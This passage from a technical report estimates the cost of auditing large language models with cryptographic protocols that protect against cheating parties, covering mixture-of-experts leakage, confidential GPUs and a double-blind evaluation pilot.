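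The parties then have to check that the weights in the protocol match the string. They need to do this only once, because the developer can share its weights with tags at the start and both parties can reuse those shares for every item. If the developer swapped in another model halfway, the tag check would fail. A plan should list the matching step as a one-time cost without a reliable price. *TensorCommitments* (2026) attaches commitments to blocks of weights and to intermediate results, so that a few proofs can replace a full rerun. The paper warns that with older, vector-based commitments, the work grows with every layer and token and soon dominates for models with billions of weights.

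A zero-knowledge proof shows that a given output came from the committed weights without revealing them. But the developer normally has to see the test item to produce the proof, so such proofs cannot replace secure inference in an audit.

None of this shows that the developer's customers use the committed model. The auditor can roughly test this by sending some non-secret prompts both to the public service and through the protocol, then comparing the answers.

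### Two parties with a dealer

Shark (2025) is the main system that protects each of two parties if the other cheats. Like SIGMA, it uses function secret sharing and a dealer, but its dealer hands out keys and random numbers that carry tags.

Xue and colleagues modelled the cost of a protocol of this type for BERT-base, starting from published semi-honest measurements. The keys grow from 17.1 GB to 37.6 GB per item, a factor of 2.2. On a fast local link, the time per item rises from 18.8 to 43.9 seconds, of which sending the keys takes 37.6 seconds. If the semi-honest keys are sent at the same speed, the remaining time grows from about 1.7 to 6.3 seconds, a factor of 3.7.

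These figures are calculated, not timed by running Shark. Xue and colleagues compare their own design against them, so they have a reason to prefer high numbers. The largest key size they give for any model, 563 GB, is 2.2 times SIGMA's 256 GB for Llama2-7B. They appear to have applied the same ratio to every model, so the 563 GB figure is not independent evidence about large models.

Newer protocols may need much less. *LightShark* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports running 1.49 to 2.69 times as fast as Shark and cutting communication for BERT-base by two-thirds. If that cut applied to the modelled keys, they would shrink to about 12.5 GB, less than the semi-honest keys take. This estimate combines two separate sources, so it only hints at how far the overhead could fall. The abstract also mentions good results on larger language models but gives no numbers.

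Xue and colleagues replace the dealer with a small protected module beside each party's graphics processor. The modules make the tagged keys locally, so offline traffic falls below 1 MB per item. In their model, BERT-base takes 3.8 seconds, 2.7 times as long as the semi-honest version of the same hardware. The ordinary semi-honest system takes 18.8 seconds. However, the modules together can recover the parties' inputs, and parties willing to trust hardware with their data have more efficient options.

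### Three computing parties

*Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) measured the overhead of malicious security by running its system with and without its checks for cheating. The protocol needs three computing parties, of which at most one may cheat. It splits every value into three shares and gives each party two of them. A hidden 7 might become 58, 20 and 29, with one party holding 58 and 20, the next 20 and 29, and the last 29 and 58. Two parties hold each share, so if one of them changes it, the copies no longer match.

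The three parties also make and check the keys themselves, so they don't need to trust a dealer. But any two parties who collude hold all three shares and can read everything. The third party also has to compute throughout the audit.

The Mosformer runs below used a link of 1 gigabit per second with a latency of 0.5 milliseconds.

| System and model | Quantity | Semi-honest | Malicious | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
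| Shark type, BERT-base (modelled) | Keys | 17.1 GB | 37.6 GB | 2.2 |
| | Total time | 18.8 s | 43.9 s | 2.3 |
| Mosformer, BERT-base, 128 tokens | Online time | 20 s | 59 s | 3.0 |
| | Offline time | 323 s | 548 s | 1.7 |
| | Online traffic | 1.15 GB | 4.60 GB | 4.0 |
| | Offline traffic | 40.4 GB | 67.4 GB | 1.7 |
| Mosformer, GPT2-base, 64 tokens | Online time | 10 s | 39 s | 4.0 |
| | Offline time | 160 s | 274 s | 1.7 |
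| | Online traffic | 0.45 GB | 3.07 GB | 6.8 |
| | Offline traffic | 20.2 GB | 33.7 GB | 1.7 |

With both phases counted, malicious security takes about 1.8 times as long and sends 1.7 to 1.8 times as much data.

Cheng and colleagues point out that the malicious version of Mosformer beats semi-honest systems such as BumbleBee, but this holds only for the online phase. Including preparation, malicious Mosformer needs 607 seconds and 72 GB on BERT-base, compared with 185 seconds and 6.4 GB for BumbleBee on the same machines.

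Mosformer can also use shorter numbers for softmax and the activation functions, which saves about 30% of the time on a small transformer. On one BERT-base test, the shorter numbers lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 89.1%. That 1.5-point loss is more than twice the standard error of the one-pass audit. With full-length numbers, the loss was 0.4 points.

### Checks hidden inside the prompt

Another approach uses the protocol's privacy to catch cheating with much less overhead. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the user hides three random tokens at random positions in the prompt. A mask keeps these tokens and the real ones from attending to each other, so the answer doesn't change. The user then compares the scores that come back for the hidden tokens with scores that a trusted party computed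 in advance using the right model. The provider can't tell which tokens are the test, so it has to run the right model on all of them.

The scores clearly distinguish different models. When Pal and colleagues reran the same model with different batch sizes, the scores differed by at most 10.9 in total. After one extra training step, they differed by at least 471. In a 128-token prompt, the three tokens add about 2% to the work.

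The method has a gap when the parties compute on shares, because the provider can see how many tokens there are and skip some. A provider that skipped one token at random would go undetected 98% of the time. Pal and colleagues therefore add one of 100 noise patterns to the vectors of the real tokens and train a small predictor to recognise the pattern in the model's output. On a Llama model with one billion weights, the predictor identified the pattern correctly about 99% of the time.

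The rule accepts a run only if the predictor is right at every position. If the predictor's errors were independent, an honest run on 128 tokens would fail 72% of the time. An auditor would therefore have to tolerate a few mismatches, which would let a developer skip a few tokens.

Pal and colleagues timed SIGMA with these checks on Llama-2-7B at 22.1 seconds per token. zkLLM, a system that produces zero-knowledge proofs for language models, took 369.7 seconds, almost 17 times as long. But 22.1 seconds can only be SIGMA's online phase. At the link speed Pal and colleagues assume, generating one party's keys and sending them would take another 237 seconds, and zkLLM would then take only about 1.4 times as long as SIGMA. Their figure for a long-distance link, 22.2 seconds, is not credible for the whole protocol, since Gupta and colleagues measured 5.72 minutes (343 seconds) under the same network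 conditions, nearly as long as zkLLM takes.

The method also assumes that the weights are public, but in an audit they are secret. Somebody has to compute the expected scores from the secret weights, so the parties would need either a third party they both trust with the model or a one-time zero-knowledge proof from the developer. The parties should also compare the scores inside the protocol and reveal only whether they match, so that the auditor never sees raw scores. The protocol in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) is also for models whose weights anyone can download.

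### Which multiplier to use

For an audit with a dealer, a planner can multiply the size of the keys by 2.2, the online traffic by 4 to 7 and the online time by 3 to 4. The online traffic factor comes from Mosformer, which is a different kind of protocol, so it is the least certain of the three. In the one-pass audit of a seven-billion-weight model with SIGMA, these factors change the bill as follows:

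| | Semi-honest | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the keys | $52,600 | $116,000 |
| Online traffic | $4,000 | $16,000–27,000 |
| Machines | $1,300 | $2,900 |
| **Total** | **$58,000** | **$135,000–145,000** |
| Duration | 5 days | 11 days |

Auditing a billion-parameter model costs about 2.4 times as much when one party may cheat. That factor comes from measurements of models with about a sixtieth as many weights, and there is no measured overhead at the billion-parameter scale to check it against.

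For two parties without a dealer, no multiplier converts BumbleBee's figures into the cost of protecting against cheating. Cheng and colleagues call malicious security for transformers in this setting an open challenge. Part of the difficulty, according to Xue and colleagues, is that without a dealer the parties have to generate the function-secret-sharing keys through a separate secure computation, which takes one round for each level of the tree.

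No one has measured the multiplier for encrypted prompts either. Pal and colleagues' hidden tokens would work with them and use only three of the 128 encrypted positions, but the problem of who computes the expected scores would remain.

An auditor limited to a semi-honest protocol can still catch simple fraud when the parties hold the totals as shares. The auditor divides the items into batches and secretly gives one batch a wrong answer key. An honest run scores close to zero on that batch, so the batch exposes a developer who adds a fixed number to every total. This check does not detect a developer who runs different weights.

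## Whether the cost is affordable for frontier models

In Das and colleagues' survey, the largest model run under standard security assumptions has 13 billion weights. Leading open models are many times larger, so the cost of auditing one can only be extrapolated. With SIGMA, the one-pass audit would cost roughly $1.5 million for a model with 405 billion weights, compared with $58,000 for one with seven billion. Encrypted prompts might cost a small fraction of that, but nobody has shown that they work at this size.

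### A dense model with 405 billion weights

Meta's flagship Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The configuration file for Llama 3.1 405B on Hugging Face lists 126 layers and a feed-forward width of 53,248. A 128-token prompt therefore needs 126 × 53,248 × 128, or 859 million, activations, 19 times as many as in Llama2-7B. At SIGMA's 267 bytes per activation, one pass sends about 230 GB in the online phase, and the one-pass audit sends 1.2 million GB.

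That rule works only between models with similar proportions. Llama 3.1 405B has a feed-forward width 3.25 times its vector length, compared with 2.7 in Llama2. Summed over all layers, its vector length and number of attention heads are only 16 times those of Llama2-7B. If all the traffic grew with those numbers instead, a pass would send about 190 GB. A larger model may also need more bits per number, which increases traffic. Gupta and colleagues used 48 bits for both Llama2 models but 51 for GPT-Neo.

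The keys are much larger than the online traffic. In SIGMA, each party appears to need eight bytes of keys per weight, plus about 4.6 KB per activation in a 128-token pass. These figures come from Llama2-7B. They predict 420 GB for Llama2-13B, and Gupta and colleagues measured 419 GB. For the 405B model, they predict 6.3 to 6.9 TB per party for each item.

Those keys take 35 to 39 minutes to transfer over a 24-gigabit link. The online phase would take 7 minutes if it scaled with the number of activations and 24 minutes if it scaled with the number of weights, so the key transfer is the bottleneck. The table uses the same prices as before, $3.60 per machine or card per hour and $0.02 per gigabyte.

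| Method | Time per item | Whole one-pass audit | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA with keys | 35–39 min | 4–4.5 months | $1.3–1.7 million |
| BumbleBee | 2.5–5 days | 36–73 years on one pair of machines | $2.4–4.8 million |
| Encrypted prompts | 35–110 min on one card | 2–7 weeks on eight cards | $11,000–36,000 |

All three rows are extrapolations. The range for SIGMA covers one to eight graphics cards per party. BumbleBee's time grows with the number of weights because multiplying by the weights takes up most of it. The encrypted-prompt row starts from the 133 seconds that You and colleagues measured for Llama-3-8B on one RTX 4090. The lower figure multiplies this by 16, the growth in total vector length, and the higher one by 50, the growth in weights.

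The last row is the cheapest and the least reliable. Huang and colleagues found that computing on encrypted data scales worse than comparison-based protocols as the number of activations or the length of the input grows, partly because ciphertexts use a lot of graphics memory. The compressed weights that Jayashankar and colleagues prepared for Llama-3-8B take up 982 GB. For a model with 405 billion weights, they would need about 50 TB, far more than the main memory of any server in these experiments. The polynomials that replace softmax and SiLU would also have to stay accurate through 126 layers instead of 32.

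Reusing the weight masks would help more at this size. The model has 62 times as many weights as Llama2-7B but only 19 times as many activations, so the masks make up almost half of the keys instead of a fifth. Reusing them for the whole audit would save about $600,000.

### Why mixture-of-experts models lose their advantage

Many newer models, including Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a gating network picks a few of them for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts in each layer, and in ordinary inference the developer runs only four of them per token.

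If the parties chose the experts openly, the choices would reveal the test. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a decoder on the choices that gpt-oss-20b made for 100 million tokens of web text. Given only the choices for new passages of 32 tokens, the decoder recovered 91.2% of the tokens exactly. The model chooses experts for each token in all 24 layers. Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that these choices can carry up to 206 bits per token, while fewer than 18 bits are enough to identify one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088.

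The attack needs many examples of text paired with expert choices. An outsider may struggle to collect these, but a developer owns the model and can generate as many as it likes. Nuriyev and Kulp did not test long passages systematically, so the recovery rate for a whole audit prompt is unknown.

Even the number of tokens each expert receives can reveal what an auditor is testing. *CryptoMoE* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that two of the 64 experts in the tenth layer of DeepSeekMoE were especially active on mathematics questions but not on other reasoning questions. A developer who saw only the counts could guess that the auditor was testing mathematics. Some systems leave such information visible. In *CipherGenome* (2026), which runs genomic mixture-of-experts models on encrypted data, the servers see the layer, the expert and the amount of data for every job.

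The simplest protection is to run every expert on every token and secretly discard the results from the unselected experts. This takes eight times as much expert computation for gpt-oss-20b and 15 times as much for QwenMoE, which uses four of 60 experts.

### Hiding the choice of expert

*SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the developer combine the experts' weights under encryption. Suppose three experts have the weights 5, 8 and 2 in the same position, and a token needs the second expert. The parties jointly produce an encrypted selection vector (0, 1, 0). The developer multiplies each weight by the matching entry and adds the results, which gives an encrypted 8. It then runs one expert with the resulting encrypted weights, without knowing which expert they came from.

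Shen and colleagues tested their system on Google's Switch-Base with 128 experts per layer and seven billion weights. For eight tokens, it took 12.1 minutes and 2.91 GB, compared with 32.3 minutes and 19.13 GB for BumbleBee running every expert. With 32 experts, it saved little time, taking 7.37 minutes compared with BumbleBee's 7.88.

BumbleBee took 7.96 minutes for eight tokens of LLaMA-7B, a dense model with about as many weights as the sparse one, on similar machines and the same type of link. Hiding the choice of expert therefore made the sparse model slower than the dense one, although the sparse model sent less than half the data. The tests covered only one chosen expert per token, and models with more than 128 experts ran out of memory.

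Zhou and colleagues instead give every expert the same number of token slots, whatever the text. DeepSeekMoE uses six of its 64 experts for each token, so in a 128-token prompt an expert receives 12 tokens on average. The protocol gives each expert 24 slots and fills the empty ones with dummy tokens. If more than 24 tokens are routed to the same expert, it processes only the 24 with the highest gating scores. The layer then computes 1,536 combinations of token and expert, compared with 768 in ordinary inference and 8,192 if every expert ran on every token.

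The table gives the times and traffic that Zhou and colleagues measured per token, multiplied by the 659,584 tokens of the one-pass audit. Their machines had a 3-gigabit link and processed 16 questions at once.

| Choice of experts | Time per token | Traffic per token | One-pass audit of DeepSeekMoE | Scaled to Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, and therefore insecure | 0.83 min | 1.33 GB | $83,000 | $500,000–550,000 |
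| Hidden by running all experts | 2.33 min | 9.16 GB | $305,000 | $1.9–2.0 million |
| Hidden by padding | 0.76 min | 2.46 GB | $93,000 | $560,000–620,000 |

The padded version is slightly faster than the open version because equal loads let the developer pack tokens for different experts into one ciphertext. DeepSeekMoE's main advantage in ordinary inference is that it uses only 2.8 of its 16.4 billion weights per token, but it loses that advantage with padding. It takes about as long per token as BumbleBee's estimate for a dense model with seven billion weights, and sends three to six times as much data, though the comparison is rough because the hardware differs.

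Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight Meta model, uses 17 of its 109 billion weights per token. The last column gives its estimated costs, which are six to seven times those of DeepSeekMoE if costs grow in proportion to weights. With padding, one pair of machines would need about six years. Zhou and colleagues measured only how padding affects this model's accuracy, because running a model this large privately needed more memory than their machine had.

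Padding also changes the model under test. Average accuracy on eight common-sense reasoning tests fell by 0.4 points for DeepSeekMoE and 0.5 for OLMoE, but did not fall for QwenMoE. Llama 4 Scout kept 98.8% of its original accuracy. Accuracy could fall further in an audit on a single subject, because more of the tokens would go to the same experts. None of the eight tests covered mathematics. The auditor can measure the loss beforehand on an open model, although a closed model may distribute tokens among its experts differently.

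### Long reasoning and agent tasks

A written answer takes longer to generate in a model with more layers, because every layer adds communication rounds to every token. SIGMA's slow-network run implies more than 80 rounds per layer, so Llama 3.1 405B would need about 10,600 rounds per token. With a round trip of 70 milliseconds, the parties would wait 12 minutes for each token and almost half a year for a 20,000-token answer. With a round trip of 0.5 milliseconds, they would wait about 30 hours for the same answer.

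Network latency slows mixture-of-experts models even more, because finding the highest gating scores takes many rounds of communication. When Zhou and colleagues moved DeepSeekMoE from the 3-gigabit link to a 400-megabit link with 40 milliseconds of latency, the time per token rose from 0.76 to 4.81 minutes.

The growing context adds even more to the cost than the waiting does. Across all layers, Llama 3.1 405B has 16 times as many attention heads as Llama2-7B. If the keys grow in the same proportion, the estimated cost of the long-reasoning audit under SIGMA rises from $6 million to about $90 million. The $6 million estimate is reliable only to an order of magnitude, so the $90 million one could be wrong by tens of millions in either direction. An error large enough to make the audit affordable seems unlikely.

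Agent tasks would take even longer to audit, since some logged sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 came to around 100,000 output tokens. For a model with 126 layers, the communication rounds alone would take six days per session inside one building and more than two years over a long-distance link. If a session's text grew to a million tokens without trimming, the model's attention layers would compare about 2,000 times as many pairs of tokens as they would for one answer in the long-reasoning audit.

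### Closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the sizes of their closed frontier models, so an outside auditor cannot estimate the cost of an audit. A developer can estimate it from two numbers, the count of weights and the product of layers and feed-forward width. Under SIGMA, each million in that product adds about 34 GB of online traffic and 590 GB of keys per party for a 128-token item. Each billion weights adds another 8 GB of keys. For a mixture of experts, the width must count every padded slot and the weights must include every expert.

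But the protocol requires the developer to reveal more than these two numbers, because the auditor has to know the architecture, including the number of layers, their widths and the number of experts. Closed developers now keep these details secret. A developer could disguise them by adding dummy layers, but each dummy layer costs as much as a real one.

### The price of the same test in the clear

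Rajore and colleagues measured 0.053 seconds per item for Llama2-7B without cryptography. If that time grows with the number of weights, the 405B model needs 3.3 card-seconds per item, and the whole one-pass audit costs about $17. SIGMA would cost nearly 90,000 times as much, and encrypted prompts roughly 650 to 2,100 times as much.

The cost of a secure audit looks less extreme compared with what evaluators spend on reasoning models. GPT-6 Astra generated 54.3 million tokens in Artificial Analysis' test suite, which would cost about $2,700 at an assumed $50 per million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 5 million tokens for a single question on Humanity's Last Exam, or up to $250 at the same price. A SIGMA audit of the 405B model would cost about $290 per item, close to that limit, but would produce one predicted token instead of millions.

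The one-pass audit, at $1.5 million, would add less than 2% to the estimated cost of training Meta's 405B flagship model. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Assuming an H100 sustains 400 trillion operations per second, that is about 26 million card-hours, or $95 million at $3.60 per hour. A developer that wanted an outside verdict on a finished model could pay for the audit once, but probably not for every new version.

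### Confidential GPUs

A confidential GPU is a much cheaper way to keep both parties' data secret. It runs a program in a sealed environment that the machine's operator should not be able to read. The developer and the auditor each encrypt their data so that only this environment can decrypt it, and the test then runs at nearly ordinary speed.

Rajore and colleagues measured 0.05354 seconds per item for Llama2-7B on an H100 with confidential computing, about 1% more than the 0.05298 seconds without it. The overhead was 18% for BERT-base, whose runs take little more than a millisecond, so the overhead seems to matter less for larger models. The model and the test set crossed the network once, 25.5 GB in total, compared with 199,000 GB under SIGMA. They tested a single card, but a model with 405 billion weights needs several, and the 1% does not include protecting the data that moves between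 them.

On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had let outside groups use this approach to test a commercial model, Gemini Flash-Lite. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluation group AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unreleased prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers. In 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had tried OpenMined's software with GPT-2 and public test questions, so neither side had a real secret to protect.

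Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which the partners call "frontier-class", is a lightweight model from an earlier generation. The pilot therefore shows that the procedure works between real organisations, but it provides little evidence about running the largest models this way.

The price is low because the parties rely on hardware for secrecy instead of a cryptographic protocol. Under the cryptographic protocols, secrecy depends on mathematics and, for SIGMA, on a dealer that does not collude. With a confidential GPU, it depends on the chip makers' designs, on their signing keys, and on nobody with physical access compromising the hardware. In the pilot, Google owned the model and ran the cloud where the test took place, so an evaluator who distrusted Google had to rely on the hardware to stop Google from accessing the test.

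Mixtures of experts may weaken that protection. Nuriyev and Kulp describe how someone with access to a machine might use its power draw or electromagnetic emissions to infer which experts are running. Their experiments began with known expert choices, so they did not demonstrate this inference on a sealed GPU. They cite Ding and colleagues, who inferred the choices from a GPU's performance counters. Balancing the work between experts would hide the pattern but require extra computation, which Nuriyev and Kulp did not measure.

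Unlike the cheaper cryptographic protocols, sealed hardware can also hide the model's architecture as well as its weights. It can give both parties signed evidence of which program ran, whereas a semi-honest protocol relies on the developer not to alter the score.

### When cryptography is worth paying for

The case for cryptographic audits is that encrypted inference is getting faster and audits can use modest tests. In published figures, BumbleBee (2025) ran BERT-base about 13 times as fast as Iron (2022), and encrypted inference on Llama-3-8B became about 12 times as fast between successive papers. Huang and colleagues expect future hardware to favour encrypted prompts because processors usually improve faster than networks.

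An auditor can also cut the cost by using a random 1,000 of the 5,153 test items. The SIGMA audit of the 405B model would then cost about $290,000, and the encrypted one between $2,000 and $7,000. The result would be less precise, but still precise enough for many pass marks.

SIGMA's main expense is falling more slowly. Ma and colleagues reduced key size much less for LLaMA models than for BERT and GPT models, and the key-size formula suggests that the savings shrink further as weight masks make up more of the key. Even after a tenfold reduction, SIGMA would cost $150,000 for a test that a confidential GPU could run for about $20. A SIGMA audit lasting more than four months might also finish after the developer had replaced the model.

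The larger obstacle is that most of the tests that separate the strongest models involve long reasoning or agent work, and no protocol in the published figures comes close to running them at an acceptable price. A multiple-choice audit can still measure knowledge, including dangerous knowledge, or compare a model's accuracy across languages.

For most audits of frontier models, a confidential GPU is therefore the sensible choice. Cryptography is worth the cost when one side cannot accept the other's hardware or host, such as when a government tests a foreign developer's model on classified questions. Even then, only short, single-pass tests look affordable, and encrypted prompts are the method to try first. Before committing to a method, the parties should try it on an open model as large as the one they want to audit.
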